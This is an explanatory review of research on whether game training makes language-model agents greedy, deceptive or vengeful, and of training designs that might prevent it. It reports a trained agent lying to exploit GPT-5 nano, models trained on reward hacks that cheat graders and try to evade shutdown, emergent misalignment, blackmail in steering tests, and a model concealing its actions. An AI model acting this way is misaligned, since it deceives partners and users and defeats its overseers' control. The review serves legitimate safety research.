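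Suppose hats are worth 10 points each to Alice and 1 to Bob, while books are worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob. If each asks only for the items they value more, both get 100 points. If both ask for everything, each gets five hats and five books, worth 55 points. If only Alice asks for everything, she gets all ten hats and five books, worth 105 points, and Bob gets five books, worth 50. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which asking for everything raises a player's score by 5 points and lowers the other's by 50, whatever the other player does.

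Trust-and-Split uses ten coins and also lets the players talk. In each round, each player receives a private rock-paper-scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. Two honest players who always let the winner have all the coins average 50 points each per round, while two players who always ask for everything average 27.5.

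### Training for points produced greed

Piche and colleagues first trained the models with a multi-agent version of GRPO, in which one model plays both sides. Each player's score is compared only with the same player's scores in other games with the same random seed, so the scoring adds no incentive to harm the rival.

All the models became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their average scores started above the level of mutual defection and drifted down towards it. In the other two games, the Qwen models did better for a while before collapsing, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and became greedy right away. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other their hands honestly but then asked for all ten coins.

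With a discount factor of 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma, the players were patient enough for either grim trigger or tit-for-tat to deter defection. Backward induction from a fixed last round doesn't seem to explain their failure to cooperate, because the researchers found no difference between training with games of fixed and random length. The more likely cause, which also keeps small networks defecting, is that cooperation benefits a player only if its partner already reciprocates. Whatever the models had learned about reciprocity from human text was apparently too weak to make cooperation worthwhile.

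A greedy agent can also exploit a model that doesn't adapt. The researchers trained a Qwen agent to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-5 nano, a small closed OpenAI model whose weights stayed fixed. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen agent began to earn more than its opponent, and the gap kept growing. It sometimes lied about which hand beats which, and GPT-5 nano accepted the lie. The same trick worked on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, whose reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that its partner was lying. The experiment with GPT-5 nano was a single run, and GPT-OSS-120B was set to low reasoning effort, so these results are weak evidence of how easily an agent could cheat the strongest current models.

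If a player with the losing hand gets all ten coins from its partner by lying, it gains 10 points and the partner loses 100. In the recalibrational theory of anger, this means the liar's welfare tradeoff ratio towards its partner is below 1/10. But the liar gains from every successful lie, so indifference to the partner is enough to explain its behaviour.

Ordinary reward training therefore produced greed, with no sign of revenge. This fits the earlier prediction that such training discourages an agent from giving up points to retaliate. However, these games were unlikely to reveal revenge even if the agents had learned it. An agent that always defects treats cheats and cooperators alike, and none of the games has a separate move that harms the partner at a loss to the agent. Split No-Comm could test for revenge if hats were worth nothing to Alice, because she would gain nothing by asking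 for them but would still take half of them from Bob. Asking for hats only after Bob had been greedy would be retaliation, while asking every time would probably be a habit left over from training.

### A learning rule that teaches retaliation

Piche and colleagues used opponent shaping to train agents that cooperate without being exploited. One opponent-shaping method, LOLA, is impractical for language models because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. They instead adapted another, Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had developed for smaller networks.

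An agent's advantage in a round is how much better it did from that round on than it did on average in comparable games. GRPO reinforces a move according to this advantage alone. Let A₁ be the agent's advantage in the current round and A₂ its partner's. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ with

A₁ + βγ × A₂ × S.

S is the sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. The number β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is a discount factor.

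If the game has gone well for the agent so far, S is positive, and moves that benefit the partner get extra credit. If it has gone badly, S is negative, and moves that hurt the partner get extra credit. The method assumes that the partner chooses moves more often the more reward it expects from them. So the agent can encourage helpful moves by increasing the partner's reward for them later in the game, and discourage harmful ones by reducing it.

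Each agent played half of its training games against its current self and half against earlier versions of itself, drawn from a stored pool, so that it kept meeting different opponents. When the researchers kept the pool but set β to zero, the agents did not learn to cooperate.

With the extra term, agents in the prisoner's dilemma learned tit-for-tat. They cooperated with each other and with a player that always cooperates. They lost the opening round to a player that always defects, then defected against it. Exact tit-for-tat scores 9 points over ten rounds against that player, only 1 point less than defecting every round would.

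In Split No-Comm, the agents earned about 86% of what full cooperation would bring, and greedy players could not easily exploit them. Piche and colleagues originally compared the agents' punishment to grim trigger, because one defection could lead to defection for the rest of the game. But in an example from the revised paper, an agent retaliates for two rounds and then returns to cooperation, so it's unclear how forgiving the agents are in this game.

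Agents in Trust-and-Split also learned to retaliate in a measured way. In one game, the partner asked for all ten coins although it had the losing hand, and the agent did the same in the next round. The partner then yielded, and the agent soon yielded too when it had the losing hand. At least in this example, the agent passes the redress test, because it stopped retaliating once the partner cooperated again.

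About six of the eight training runs reached high scores. In Trust-and-Split, the agents in the other two ended up always acting greedily. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a growing numerical mismatch between the software that generated the model's text and the software that trained the model, which led to bad updates and eventually to garbled answers.

Retaliation seems to have protected the successful agents. Agents trained on the two players' combined score cooperated fully with each other, but greedy players exploited them. A new agent trained with ordinary GRPO against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, although the same kind of training had taught an agent to cheat GPT-5 nano.

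The game's rewards alone had produced only greed. The designers supplied the retaliation, as with many of the small agents described earlier. But the designers gave the agents only a general rule for learning, without specifying what counted as an offence or how to punish it, and the agents worked out a form of punishment suited to each game.

Opponent shaping can also train language models to exploit others, as it did with small networks. According to Piche and colleagues, Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used a method called ShapeLLM to produce agents that steer opponents into outcomes the agents can exploit.

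### Would these agents punish in the last round?

The three games have no separate punishment move, so they can't show whether these agents would give up points to punish. Piche and colleagues also don't report testing punishment in a last round or in one-off games with strangers. The closest evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, whose Gemini sellers stopped punishing in the final round. However, those agents appear to have been ordinary released models with no training in the game.

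The formula gives a reason to expect something different from Advantage Alignment. With the researchers' settings for the prisoner's dilemma (β = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and all points divided by 5), the credit for a move is proportional to

A₁ + 0.09 × A₂ × S

when we measure everything in points. Now suppose the last round included a move that gives up 1 point to make the partner lose 3. Ordinary training would give this move a credit of −1 and make it less likely. If the partner's earlier defections had brought S down to −6, Advantage Alignment would give it

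−1 + 0.09 × (−3) × (−6) = +0.62

and make it more likely. The credit is positive whenever S is below about −3.7. An agent trained this way could learn to ignore a small offence and to punish a larger one in the last round, at a loss to itself and with no future to protect.

This would be a retaliatory disposition by the definition used here, produced by a method meant to produce cooperation. It makes sense as a commitment device, because a partner that has learned over many games to expect punishment in the last round has less reason to defect in the round before. But this is a prediction from the formula and might not hold in training, for example if agents rarely tried the punishing move when S was low enough.

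S starts at zero in every game, so the rule gives an agent no reason to punish a new partner for what an old one did. But if the new partner cheats, the agent will probably retaliate as it did in training, even if the two will never meet again.

Piche and colleagues also found that a large β can make agents destructive. The extra term is the product of two advantages, which is positive when both are negative, so agents could increase the term by doing badly themselves. They avoided this by using the smallest β that reliably prevented greed, which ranged from 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma to 2 in Trust-and-Split.

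### Rewards for good conduct

Developers can also change what an agent is rewarded for. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When they rewarded it with the game's own points, it learned to defect. They trained other copies with moral rewards, including a utilitarian reward based on both players' points. A deontological (rule-based) reward penalised the model only for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated.

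The models trained on the deontological rule mostly defected after a partner defected. They did the same in other games, where their opponent moved at random and punishment could not change its behaviour. The rule alone doesn't explain this, because it penalises neither move after a defection. The models may have learned to retaliate from human text, or they may have learned from the penalties that defecting is wrong only against cooperators. They also could not have known at the start that their opponent was random. Still, this is one of the few cases in which a trained language model kept retaliating when retaliation could achieve nothing.

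Game training can give a model a preference without trial and error. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers calculated the best moves for a purely selfish player and for a moral one in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate these moves, and its play in economic games shifted accordingly. A developer could use the same procedure with a formula for a vengeful player, such as Friedman and Singh's, to test how easily a language model acquires a preference for revenge.

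Practice in games doesn't always help agents cooperate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) took agents through a series of increasingly complex games before a group project with punishment. This lowered their payoffs in the project by 27.4%, which could mean that the agents punished more or just contributed less. By contrast, letting agents exchange a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3% in a four-player game where everyone does best if all cooperate. The choice of game may also affect what carries over to other tasks. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports less harmful behaviour elsewhere after moral training in group projects, but not after training in two-player reciprocity games.

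### Competing to win

Some training methods use games that leave no room for cooperation. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play in noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. The reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. This scoring makes the negotiation purely competitive, because a deal that benefits both sides equally earns neither side a reward.

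The training was meant to improve reasoning, and it raised one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached 39.7%. Developers therefore have a practical reason to train models this way, regardless of how it affects the models' dispositions.

Relative scoring can make other agents' losses a proxy for reward, and zero-sum games are an extreme case of it. Play within the game can't show whether a model has learned this proxy, because whatever hurts the opponent also helps the model. Higher scores on mathematics tests can't show it either. An experimenter would have to put the trained model into a mixed-motive game and see whether it gives up points to harm a partner more often than it did before training.

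In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that compete for an audience. Two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign messages or social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose the message they preferred in each pair, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. In some versions, they also trained the models to predict what the audience would think.

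The trained models usually won more often and behaved worse. The Qwen model's posts beat those of its untrained version about 57.5% of the time, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, however, and the share of the Llama model's posts containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to as low as 5.53%.

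Some of the campaign messages attacked political opponents more fiercely after training, but this wasn't retaliation, because each model was given only a description of the candidate, product or news story and nothing its rival had written. El and Zou's results show that competition can make a model less honest, but they can't show whether it also makes a model vindictive, because no model had a rival it could harm or punish.

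### What AI developers are known to do

The effect of harming another agent differs greatly between these kinds of training.

| Training | Example | What harming another agent does | What retaliation could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with a common task | Moonshot's Agent Swarm | Usually makes the task harder and lowers the team's reward | Little, since nobody gains by cheating |
| Zero-sum self-play | *SPIRAL* | Raises the agent's own reward, provoked or not | Nothing beyond ordinary competition |
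| Mixed-motive games | Piche and colleagues | May pay at first, depending on how the partner responds | Protection from greedy partners that adapt |

Most of what developers have published concerns teams. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a group of sub-agents that work on one task under an orchestrator, a main agent that creates them, assigns their roles and tools, and combines their results. Sub-agents like these have little opportunity to learn retaliation. They serve the same task, report to the orchestrator and may never work together again, so a reputation for retaliating would be of little use. Rewarding each sub-agent separately could still create conflict within a team, as Jha and colleagues found.

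Zhang collected 84 papers and systems relevant to training teams of language models, up to May 2026. Of the 51 for which he identifies a type of reward, 10 give the whole team a shared reward and only 4 use purely individual ones. Many of the rest reward the orchestrator for dividing up the work well or combine several kinds of reward. Zhang chose the collection by hand, so these numbers don't measure how common each kind of training is in the field.

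Moonshot has expanded Agent Swarm since its launch and reports that its Kimi K2.6 model can run up to 300 sub-agents for 4,000 coordinated steps. K2.6 also came with an early version of Claw Groups, which coordinates agents from different companies. These agents may serve users with conflicting interests, so mixed motives could arise in use even if training never included them.

Less is known about other large developers. Anthropic has described how sixteen copies of Claude worked in parallel to build a C compiler, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses whether it trains models to coordinate this way. The public material that Zhang reviewed also doesn't show whether either company trains models against agents with opposing interests, how it would divide the rewards, or whether agents would remember each other from one task to the next.

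Even the experiments by Piche and colleagues meet only some of the conditions that the theory of vengefulness requires. Their agents play repeatedly, see their partner's past moves within a game and learn from the total score. But each new game erases this history, so an agent can't gain a reputation that makes strangers more careful. An experimenter could make reputation possible by showing each agent a record of its partner's previous games before the first move. The basic experiments need little compute. One training run takes about six hours on a single high-end graphics processor for the prisoner's dilemma and 48 hours for Trust-and-Split. Small groups can therefore do mixed-motive training regardless of what the largest developers do.

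## Does a learned punishment policy become a general trait?

An agent that learns to punish cheaters in a game may have learned only how to play that game. The safety concern is how it behaves elsewhere, for example when a supplier misleads it or another company's agent breaks an agreement. Researchers don't yet seem to have trained a language model to punish in a game and then tested how it treats wrongdoers outside it. The closest evidence comes from models trained on other narrow tasks and from attempts to find something like anger inside a model.

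### Traits that come in bundles

A wider change is more likely if models learn traits in bundles, the latent personas mentioned at the start. In human text, a character who enjoys humiliating a rival often holds grudges and lies too. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, think the assistant character that users talk to is mostly a recombination of such personas. If so, training that strengthens one trait may bring out others that it never rewarded.

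They cite a toy experiment by Fabien Roger that shows this pattern without any human traits. Early training taught a model to treat certain passwords as a group. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) then taught it to write some of those passwords, and it began writing the others too.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies spite and punitiveness, used to concentrate on suffering that results from conflict between AI systems. It now also considers systems that might want to cause suffering outside any conflict, which makes these traits more important to it. It can't experiment on the future systems it worries about, so it looks for findings that would be useful in many different scenarios.

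The Center also argues that some tendencies are hard to train away directly, because a scheming model can earn as much reward as a well-behaved one. Spite is hard to train away for the same reason. If a spiteful agent and a fair one both punish only cheaters during training, a developer can't tell them apart by their scores.

However, the Center cautions that its account of the assistant character probably fits instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, better than it fits reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Training for points in a game is closer to the latter. A score measures only how well a move worked, without the clues an example answer contains about what kind of character would write it.

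Warncke, Riché and Tan acknowledge that strong enough training might produce some tendencies regardless of the persona a model starts with. One reader of their article objected that heavy reinforcement learning already gives current models a central character, much as a person who plays many roles still has one self. If that's right, an agent's experience in games could shape this character directly, and human text would be a less reliable guide to the result.

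### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence that a narrowly trained behavior can become a general trait comes from models trained to write insecure code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

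Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They found nothing similar when they trained models on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. They suggest that the model responds to the intent behind the examples as well as to the code itself.

The intent behind punishment could also make a large difference to the traits an agent develops. An agent that fines a cheat under rules everyone knows resembles a fair referee, while one that ruins a partner over a small slip resembles a bully. On the persona account, learning to act like the referee should bring out different traits from learning to act like the bully, even if both earn the same score.

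Training examples don't have to be openly harmful to make a model misaligned. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on expressions of unpopular taste in areas such as music and architecture. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original emergent misalignment research. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that number sequences written by a misaligned model can make another model misaligned, even after researchers remove numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A developer who trained new agents on records of a vengeful agent's games might therefore pass on some of its vengefulness even after deleting every act of revenge, though nobody has tested this.

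*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) is closer to game training, because its examples show a model exploiting the way its work is scored. According to the abstract, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models on more than a thousand examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then cheated in new settings and preferred graders who knew less. The full-size GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown.

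Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied traits closer to spite. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, they trained models to give the most extreme answers to personality questionnaires on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). They made eight versions of each of seven models, including "light" versions that learned the opposite answers. The largest training set had only about 140 statements.

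The tests used different questions. In some dilemmas, the harmful choice was wrong both by its consequences and by ordinary moral rules. The original models endorsed harm in 22.3% of these cases, and the models trained on all three traits did so in 44.3%. Models trained only on Machiavellian answers, which formed the smallest training set at 36 statements, endorsed it in 54.0%. Models trained on all three traits also told more lies that benefited themselves at someone else's expense, averaging 1.44 out of a possible 3, compared with 1.03 for the original models.

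Training on one trait also strengthened others. Training on narcissistic answers raised the average psychopathy score from 2.16 to 3.36 on a five-point scale. On another scale, where a lower score means taking more pleasure in others' pain, the Machiavellian models scored 2.39 and the original models 4.64. Taking pleasure in others' pain is close to spite, but the models only answered questions. Agreeing with one nasty statement after learning to agree with others is also a smaller change than praising dictatorship after learning to write insecure code.

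These studies of insecure code, reward hacking and dark personality traits all used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The examples all showed some kind of bad conduct. None of the models learned to punish by playing a game. Taylor and colleagues say their result needs to be confirmed with more realistic tasks and training methods.

A model that learns from a score could also learn any of several reasons for punishing. In an essay that the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its research, Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) distinguish between exploring what to do and exploring why to do it. Suppose a model punishes cheats 100 times during training. Half the time it first writes that punishment should restore cooperation, and half the time that the cheat deserves to suffer. If the punishments work equally well, training reinforces both reasons equally.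 Whichever reason the model starts with could become its usual one, so what it learned from human text may matter even when the training contains no examples to imitate.

### Cooperation can spread too

The same kind of training can also spread good conduct. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on arguments for cooperating in the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma in which two teams of five each discuss their move and then vote. A larger model, Kimi-K2, supplied the arguments. The researchers kept only examples in which it cooperated on principle, whatever the other team did, and removed any retaliatory reasoning.

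The researchers then put the trained model into Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents need two kinds of food and must trade to survive. Either side can break a deal. All the agents were instructed to exploit others, yet 91.5% of the trained agents' encounters ended in a completed trade, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents. Old age, rather than starvation, caused 85% of deaths among the trained agents, compared with 13% among the untrained ones.

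The content of the training seems to explain the change. When Hsing and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on general reasoning problems, teams made up entirely of these agents cooperated in only 31% of rounds in the Red-Black Game, compared with 95.6% for teams of agents trained on cooperative arguments. Sugarscape trades still resemble a prisoner's dilemma, though, so the cooperative habit didn't have to generalize far.

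Hsing and colleagues also argue that training gave the agents a disposition that reshaped their beliefs, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Each agent started with a score of −0.8 on a scale from −1 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism), and could adjust it after every encounter according to how fair the encounter seemed. The average score rose by only 0.046 among the trained agents and by 0.002 among the untrained ones. The trained agents also completed far more trades, which gave them many more reasons to raise their scores.

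Agents can also influence each other by talking. A single trained agent among four untrained teammates raised their team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. When the researchers let it announce its vote but not argue for it, the rate was only 38%. An agent trained to argue for defection cut cooperation from 62% to 13% in teams of Llama models. A vengeful agent might persuade others to retaliate on its behalf. Because Hsing and colleagues removed retaliatory reasoning from the cooperative examples, their study can't show whether a habit of punishing cheats would carry over as cooperation did.

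There is a little evidence from reinforcement learning. Tennant and colleagues trained models on a rule against betraying cooperators, and these models mostly defected against defectors in other games as well, even though this achieved nothing. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* reports that training changed agents' social behaviour in ways that depended on the reward. But these results come from games, which a model may recognise as similar to those it trained on.

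### Looking for anger inside the model

If training in a game made a model more vengeful in general, researchers might be able to see the change in its activations, the lists of numbers it uses to represent the text it is working on. Researchers find a direction for an emotion by comparing activations on text that involves the emotion with activations on other text.

Suppose the model had only three such numbers. If they averaged (2, 1, 0) on stories about angry characters and (0, 1, 1) on other stories, the difference, (2, 0, −1), would be an anger direction. To steer the model towards anger, researchers add a multiple of this direction to its activations while it writes. For example, adding half of it to (1, 1, 1) gives (2, 1, 0.5). Subtracting a multiple steers the model away from anger.

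In the test described earlier, Anthropic found that blackmail became more common both when it steered the model moderately towards anger and when it weakened the model's "nervous" pattern. Weakening that pattern may have increased blackmail by removing the model's hesitation. Anger might work partly in the same way, by making the model less cautious instead of more hostile.

The anger pattern also appeared without steering. When a user asked for help increasing engagement among young, low-income people who showed "high-spending behavior", the pattern was active throughout the model's reasoning. Nobody had wronged the model itself, so this looks more like an observer's indignation than a victim's wish to retaliate.

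A model could have an angry disposition even though these patterns mostly follow the emotion in the current text. A short-tempered person is calm most of the day but gets angry easily. The equivalent in a model would be an anger pattern that even slight mistreatment activates, and training could plausibly make the pattern more sensitive. The patterns come from the initial training on text, but later training changes how strongly they respond. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, later training strengthened "broody" and "gloomy" and weakened "exasperated".

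Evidence from bargaining is less direct. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by describing the emotion in the instructions or by steering the model's activations. As the responder in an ultimatum game, the model rejected more unfair offers under sadness and disgust, as people do, so a rise in rejections is not a reliable sign of anger. Anger did lead the model to recommend harsher punishment in written legal cases, but it was judging strangers and gave up nothing to punish them.

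The two methods also worked differently. When the instructions described an emotion, the model tended to reason about how someone feeling it ought to act, and then exaggerated that behavior. When they described anger, for example, it gambled more, even when a gamble was worth less on average than a sure payment. A model that behaves vengefully because its instructions describe an angry character may similarly be acting out a common idea of how angry people behave.

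Steering the model towards anger made it give more to welfare recipients, even though angry people tend to give less. Tak and colleagues suggest that their anger direction may mix anger at a particular person with moral outrage. That would make it a poor measure of vengefulness, because people outraged by injustice may want to help its victims, whereas vengeful people want to hurt the offender.

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) raises the more basic possibility that a direction found from emotional stories represents the situations in them rather than the emotions, because people describe situations in emotional language. The "desperate" pattern, for instance, might represent having few options left. What looks like anger in the blackmail test could represent an employee exposing a manager's misconduct, in which case strengthening it would make the model continue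 that kind of story.

Peiris points to Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which strengthening positive emotions increased destructive actions and strengthening negative ones reduced them. Strengthening "perfectionist", a personality trait rather than an emotion, had the same restraining effect as strengthening "paranoia". This is easier to explain if both patterns represent a situation that calls for care. The evidence is inconclusive because Anthropic did not report emotion measurements for some of the most important cases, in which the model concealed what it had done.

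Steering can show that strengthening the anger direction changes a model's behaviour. It doesn't show that the model uses that direction without intervention, or that it wants the offender to suffer. Finding no change along the anger direction wouldn't rule out such a motive either, because a model that planned its revenge calmly might not show one.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train a model in a game where punishing raises its score, then see whether it also punishes in other settings where punishing doesn't. The small Qwen agents that Piche and colleagues trained to cooperate selectively would be a natural starting point, but their games would need a separate punishment move. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to take 3 from its partner, and its partners cheat until it punishes them, then cooperate for three rounds. If each act of cheating would have lost the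 agent 2 points, punishing saves it 6 points, for a net gain of 5. Because this gain comes within the same game, ordinary training on the agent's total score should reinforce punishment.

The experiment would need several versions of the training to show what causes any change.

| Training | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Punishing cheats raises the agent's score | Whether successful punishment carries over to other settings |
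| The same game, but partners ignore punishment | Whether playing the game and meeting cheats is enough to change the model |
| Harming any partner raises the agent's score | Whether rewarding unprovoked harm produces spite instead of retaliation |
| Imitating records of successful punishers | Whether a trait spreads more through imitation than through learning from points |
| No game training | How often the model already punishes |

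Piche and colleagues also compared their agents with an untrained model instructed to play something like tit-for-tat. A similar comparison would be useful here, with an untrained model instructed to punish. If it stops punishing once the experimenter removes the instructions, the tests can distinguish a temporary role from a change in the model itself.

The four tests described at the start would then use ordinary work tasks that don't mention the game. In the last-round test, the trained agent could share computing time with a partner for five days. On the last day, the partner takes more than they agreed, and the trained agent can give up one hour of its own time to make the partner lose three. In the stranger test, a one-time seller could deliver faulty data, and the agent could spend part of its budget to harm the seller without anyone else finding out.

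In one test, the experimenter would vary how much the agent must give up to punish and whether the offender can still change its behaviour. In the redress test, the experimenter would randomly choose which offenders return what they took, plus compensation. Ufeoshi and colleagues left that choice to the agents.

Each scenario also needs a version in which the partner has done nothing wrong. An agent that harms innocent partners just as often has learned a general habit of harming, or spite, rather than retaliation. A choice between four points and five, with no partner involved, would check whether the agent seeks points at all.

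The experimenter should also vary the format of the tests, from scenarios that look like the game to ordinary emails. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when their questions resembled the training examples, and they also trained models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared. Punishment across all formats would be much better evidence of a general trait than punishment only in the game-like format, which would suggest a narrow habit.

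Detecting a small rise in the punishment rate, such as from 2% to 5%, would take roughly 600 independent trials for each model. The experimenter would also need to repeat the training several times, because running more trials on one model can't show whether another training run would give the same result.

Researchers could also find a direction for anger in the model's activations before the game training, then check whether being cheated in settings unrelated to the game activates it more strongly after training. If it does, they could suppress that direction and see whether the agent stops giving up points to punish. To address Peiris's objection, they would also need to find directions for features of the situation, such as enforcing a rule or having no other options, and compare the effects of suppressing those with the effects of suppressing the anger direction.

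A simpler explanation for useless punishment could be that the model never learned punishment can be useless, because every punishment in training led to better behaviour. Some training games should therefore end in a round that the agent knows is final, where punishing only loses points. If a model learns to stop punishing in those rounds but still punishes in the last round of an unfamiliar task, its tendency to punish would have generalised more widely than its judgement about when punishing helps.

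## Training designs that might avoid retaliatory dispositions

Nobody seems to have shown that any remedy reduces punishing behavior that a language model learned in games. The case for each proposed design rests on game theory, experiments with small agents, or studies of other unwanted habits in language models. The designs also address different causes of retaliation. For example, scoring agents on their own points does nothing about vengeful behavior that a language model learned from human text.

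### Scores and tasks

An agent scored against its rivals can gain by harming them even if they have done nothing wrong. Macé and colleagues therefore suggest selecting models on their own scores wherever candidate models interact. This is easy, since a developer who can rank agents already has each agent's score. It removes the reward for unprovoked harm, but retaliation can still raise an agent's own score in repeated games. Piche and colleagues trained each agent on its own points, and the agents still became greedy.

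Another suggestion is to replace zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills. *SPIRAL* used zero-sum games to improve reasoning, so a developer could rescore its negotiation game by each side's own gains and test whether reasoning improves as much. If it doesn't, the safer task would leave the model less able to compete with other models. Macé and colleagues make an exception for debate, a safety method in which two models argue opposite sides so that a judge can spot errors, because the method depends on the models opposing each other.

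They would also remove games like Chicken, in which a player's best reply to aggression is to back down. The two-seller market described earlier has this feature, and so do many real negotiations. An agent that never met such situations in training might handle them badly.

The timing of these changes may matter too. If motives that form early in training tend to last, competitive tasks do the most harm at the start. If those motives fade as training continues, the total amount of competitive training matters more. Macé and colleagues don't know which is closer to the truth.

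A developer can also reward agents for others' gains. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma receives its own points plus w times its partner's. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates if w is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so the agent cooperates if w is above 1/4.

At w = 1, the agent maximises the two players' combined score. It cooperates even with a partner that always defects, because cooperating earns the pair 5 points each round and defecting earns them 2. After ten rounds the partner has 50 points and the agent has none. This is why greedy players could exploit the agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the combined score.

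A smaller weight causes a different problem. At w = 1/2, each agent does best to defect against a cooperator but cooperate with a defector, which turns the game into a version of Chicken. Making agents somewhat altruistic can therefore create a new incentive to commit to defecting, because each agent would benefit from convincing the other that it will defect no matter what.

### Mistakes, partners and amends

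A disposition to punish harshly can survive training if agents never act on it. Adding accidental defections forces them to act on it and lose points as a result. For example, a designer could make players do the opposite of what they intend in 5% of moves, then compare grim trigger with a rule that answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a quarter of defections.

| Points over 100 rounds | Grim trigger | Forgiving rule |
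|---|---|---|
| Playing a copy of itself | 135 | 283 |
| Playing a partner that always tries to defect | 114 | 87 |
| What that partner earns | 118 | 219 |

Two grim-trigger players cooperate for about ten rounds until the first mistake, then defect almost all the time. The forgiving pair keeps returning to cooperation and earns more than twice as much, a difference of 148 points. A difference that large would be very likely to affect training, whereas the disadvantage of never forgiving could easily have no effect when mistakes are very rare.

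A forgiving agent loses 27 points to a persistent defector, but the defector still earns less than the 285 or so it would get by cooperating. However, forgiving a third of defections, the most the earlier example allowed, would be slightly too lenient at this error rate, because a partner could gain by alternating between cooperating and defecting.

Too much noise makes cooperation hard to learn. Noise also selects for lenient behaviour rather than a particular motive, so an agent could learn to punish briefly and still value the harm it causes. Finally, agents learn about the kinds of accident they meet in training, so an agent trained with random wrong moves may not recognise a lost message or a misread contract as an accident.

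Training with varied partners can teach an agent to recognize when punishment is useless. Some partners should reform after a mild punishment, some should ignore it, and some should never offend. Weis and colleagues found that mixing learning agents with fixed strategies also helped their agents cooperate, but the agents learned extortion on the way. A developer who adds weak partners therefore needs to check that the agent isn't learning to exploit them.

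Agents also need a way to make amends. If a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma hands over 3 of its 5 points, the victim ends up with the 3 it would have earned from cooperation. The defector keeps 2, so it has gained nothing by defecting, and the pair can cooperate in the next round without retaliation. GPT-5.5 and Gemini resumed cooperation after compensation in the games run by Ufeoshi and colleagues, so some released models can understand such an option.

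*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) builds something like compensation into the training reward. In its method, DRIVE, an agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. A neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. With two agents, DRIVE adds this difference to the first agent's reward and subtracts it from the neighbour's.

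Suppose two agents have averaged 3 points each and one defects, getting 5 while the other gets 0. The difference is about −2, so the defector ends up with 3 and the victim with 2. If the defector keeps defecting until the victim's average is close to 0, the difference becomes −5, so the defector ends up with 0 and the victim with 5. Because the method uses averages, it responds more strongly to steady exploitation than to a single bad round.

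Altmann and colleagues prove that the exchange between DRIVE agents makes mutual cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma, but not that agents will always learn to cooperate. DRIVE agents also kept cooperating when the researchers rescaled the payoffs, while an earlier method worked only with the original payoffs. The exchange depends on agents reporting their rewards truthfully. It also doesn't protect them against agents that don't take part, so agents that have relied on it may be easy to exploit after training.

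### Contracts, mediators and leaving

Vengefulness was useful in Friedman and Singh's trust game because a partner could get 2 units by cheating and only 1 by cooperating. A contract can remove that temptation. If the partner first deposits 1.5 units with a third party and forfeits them by cheating, it gains only 0.5 units from cheating, so the investor can trust it without being vengeful.

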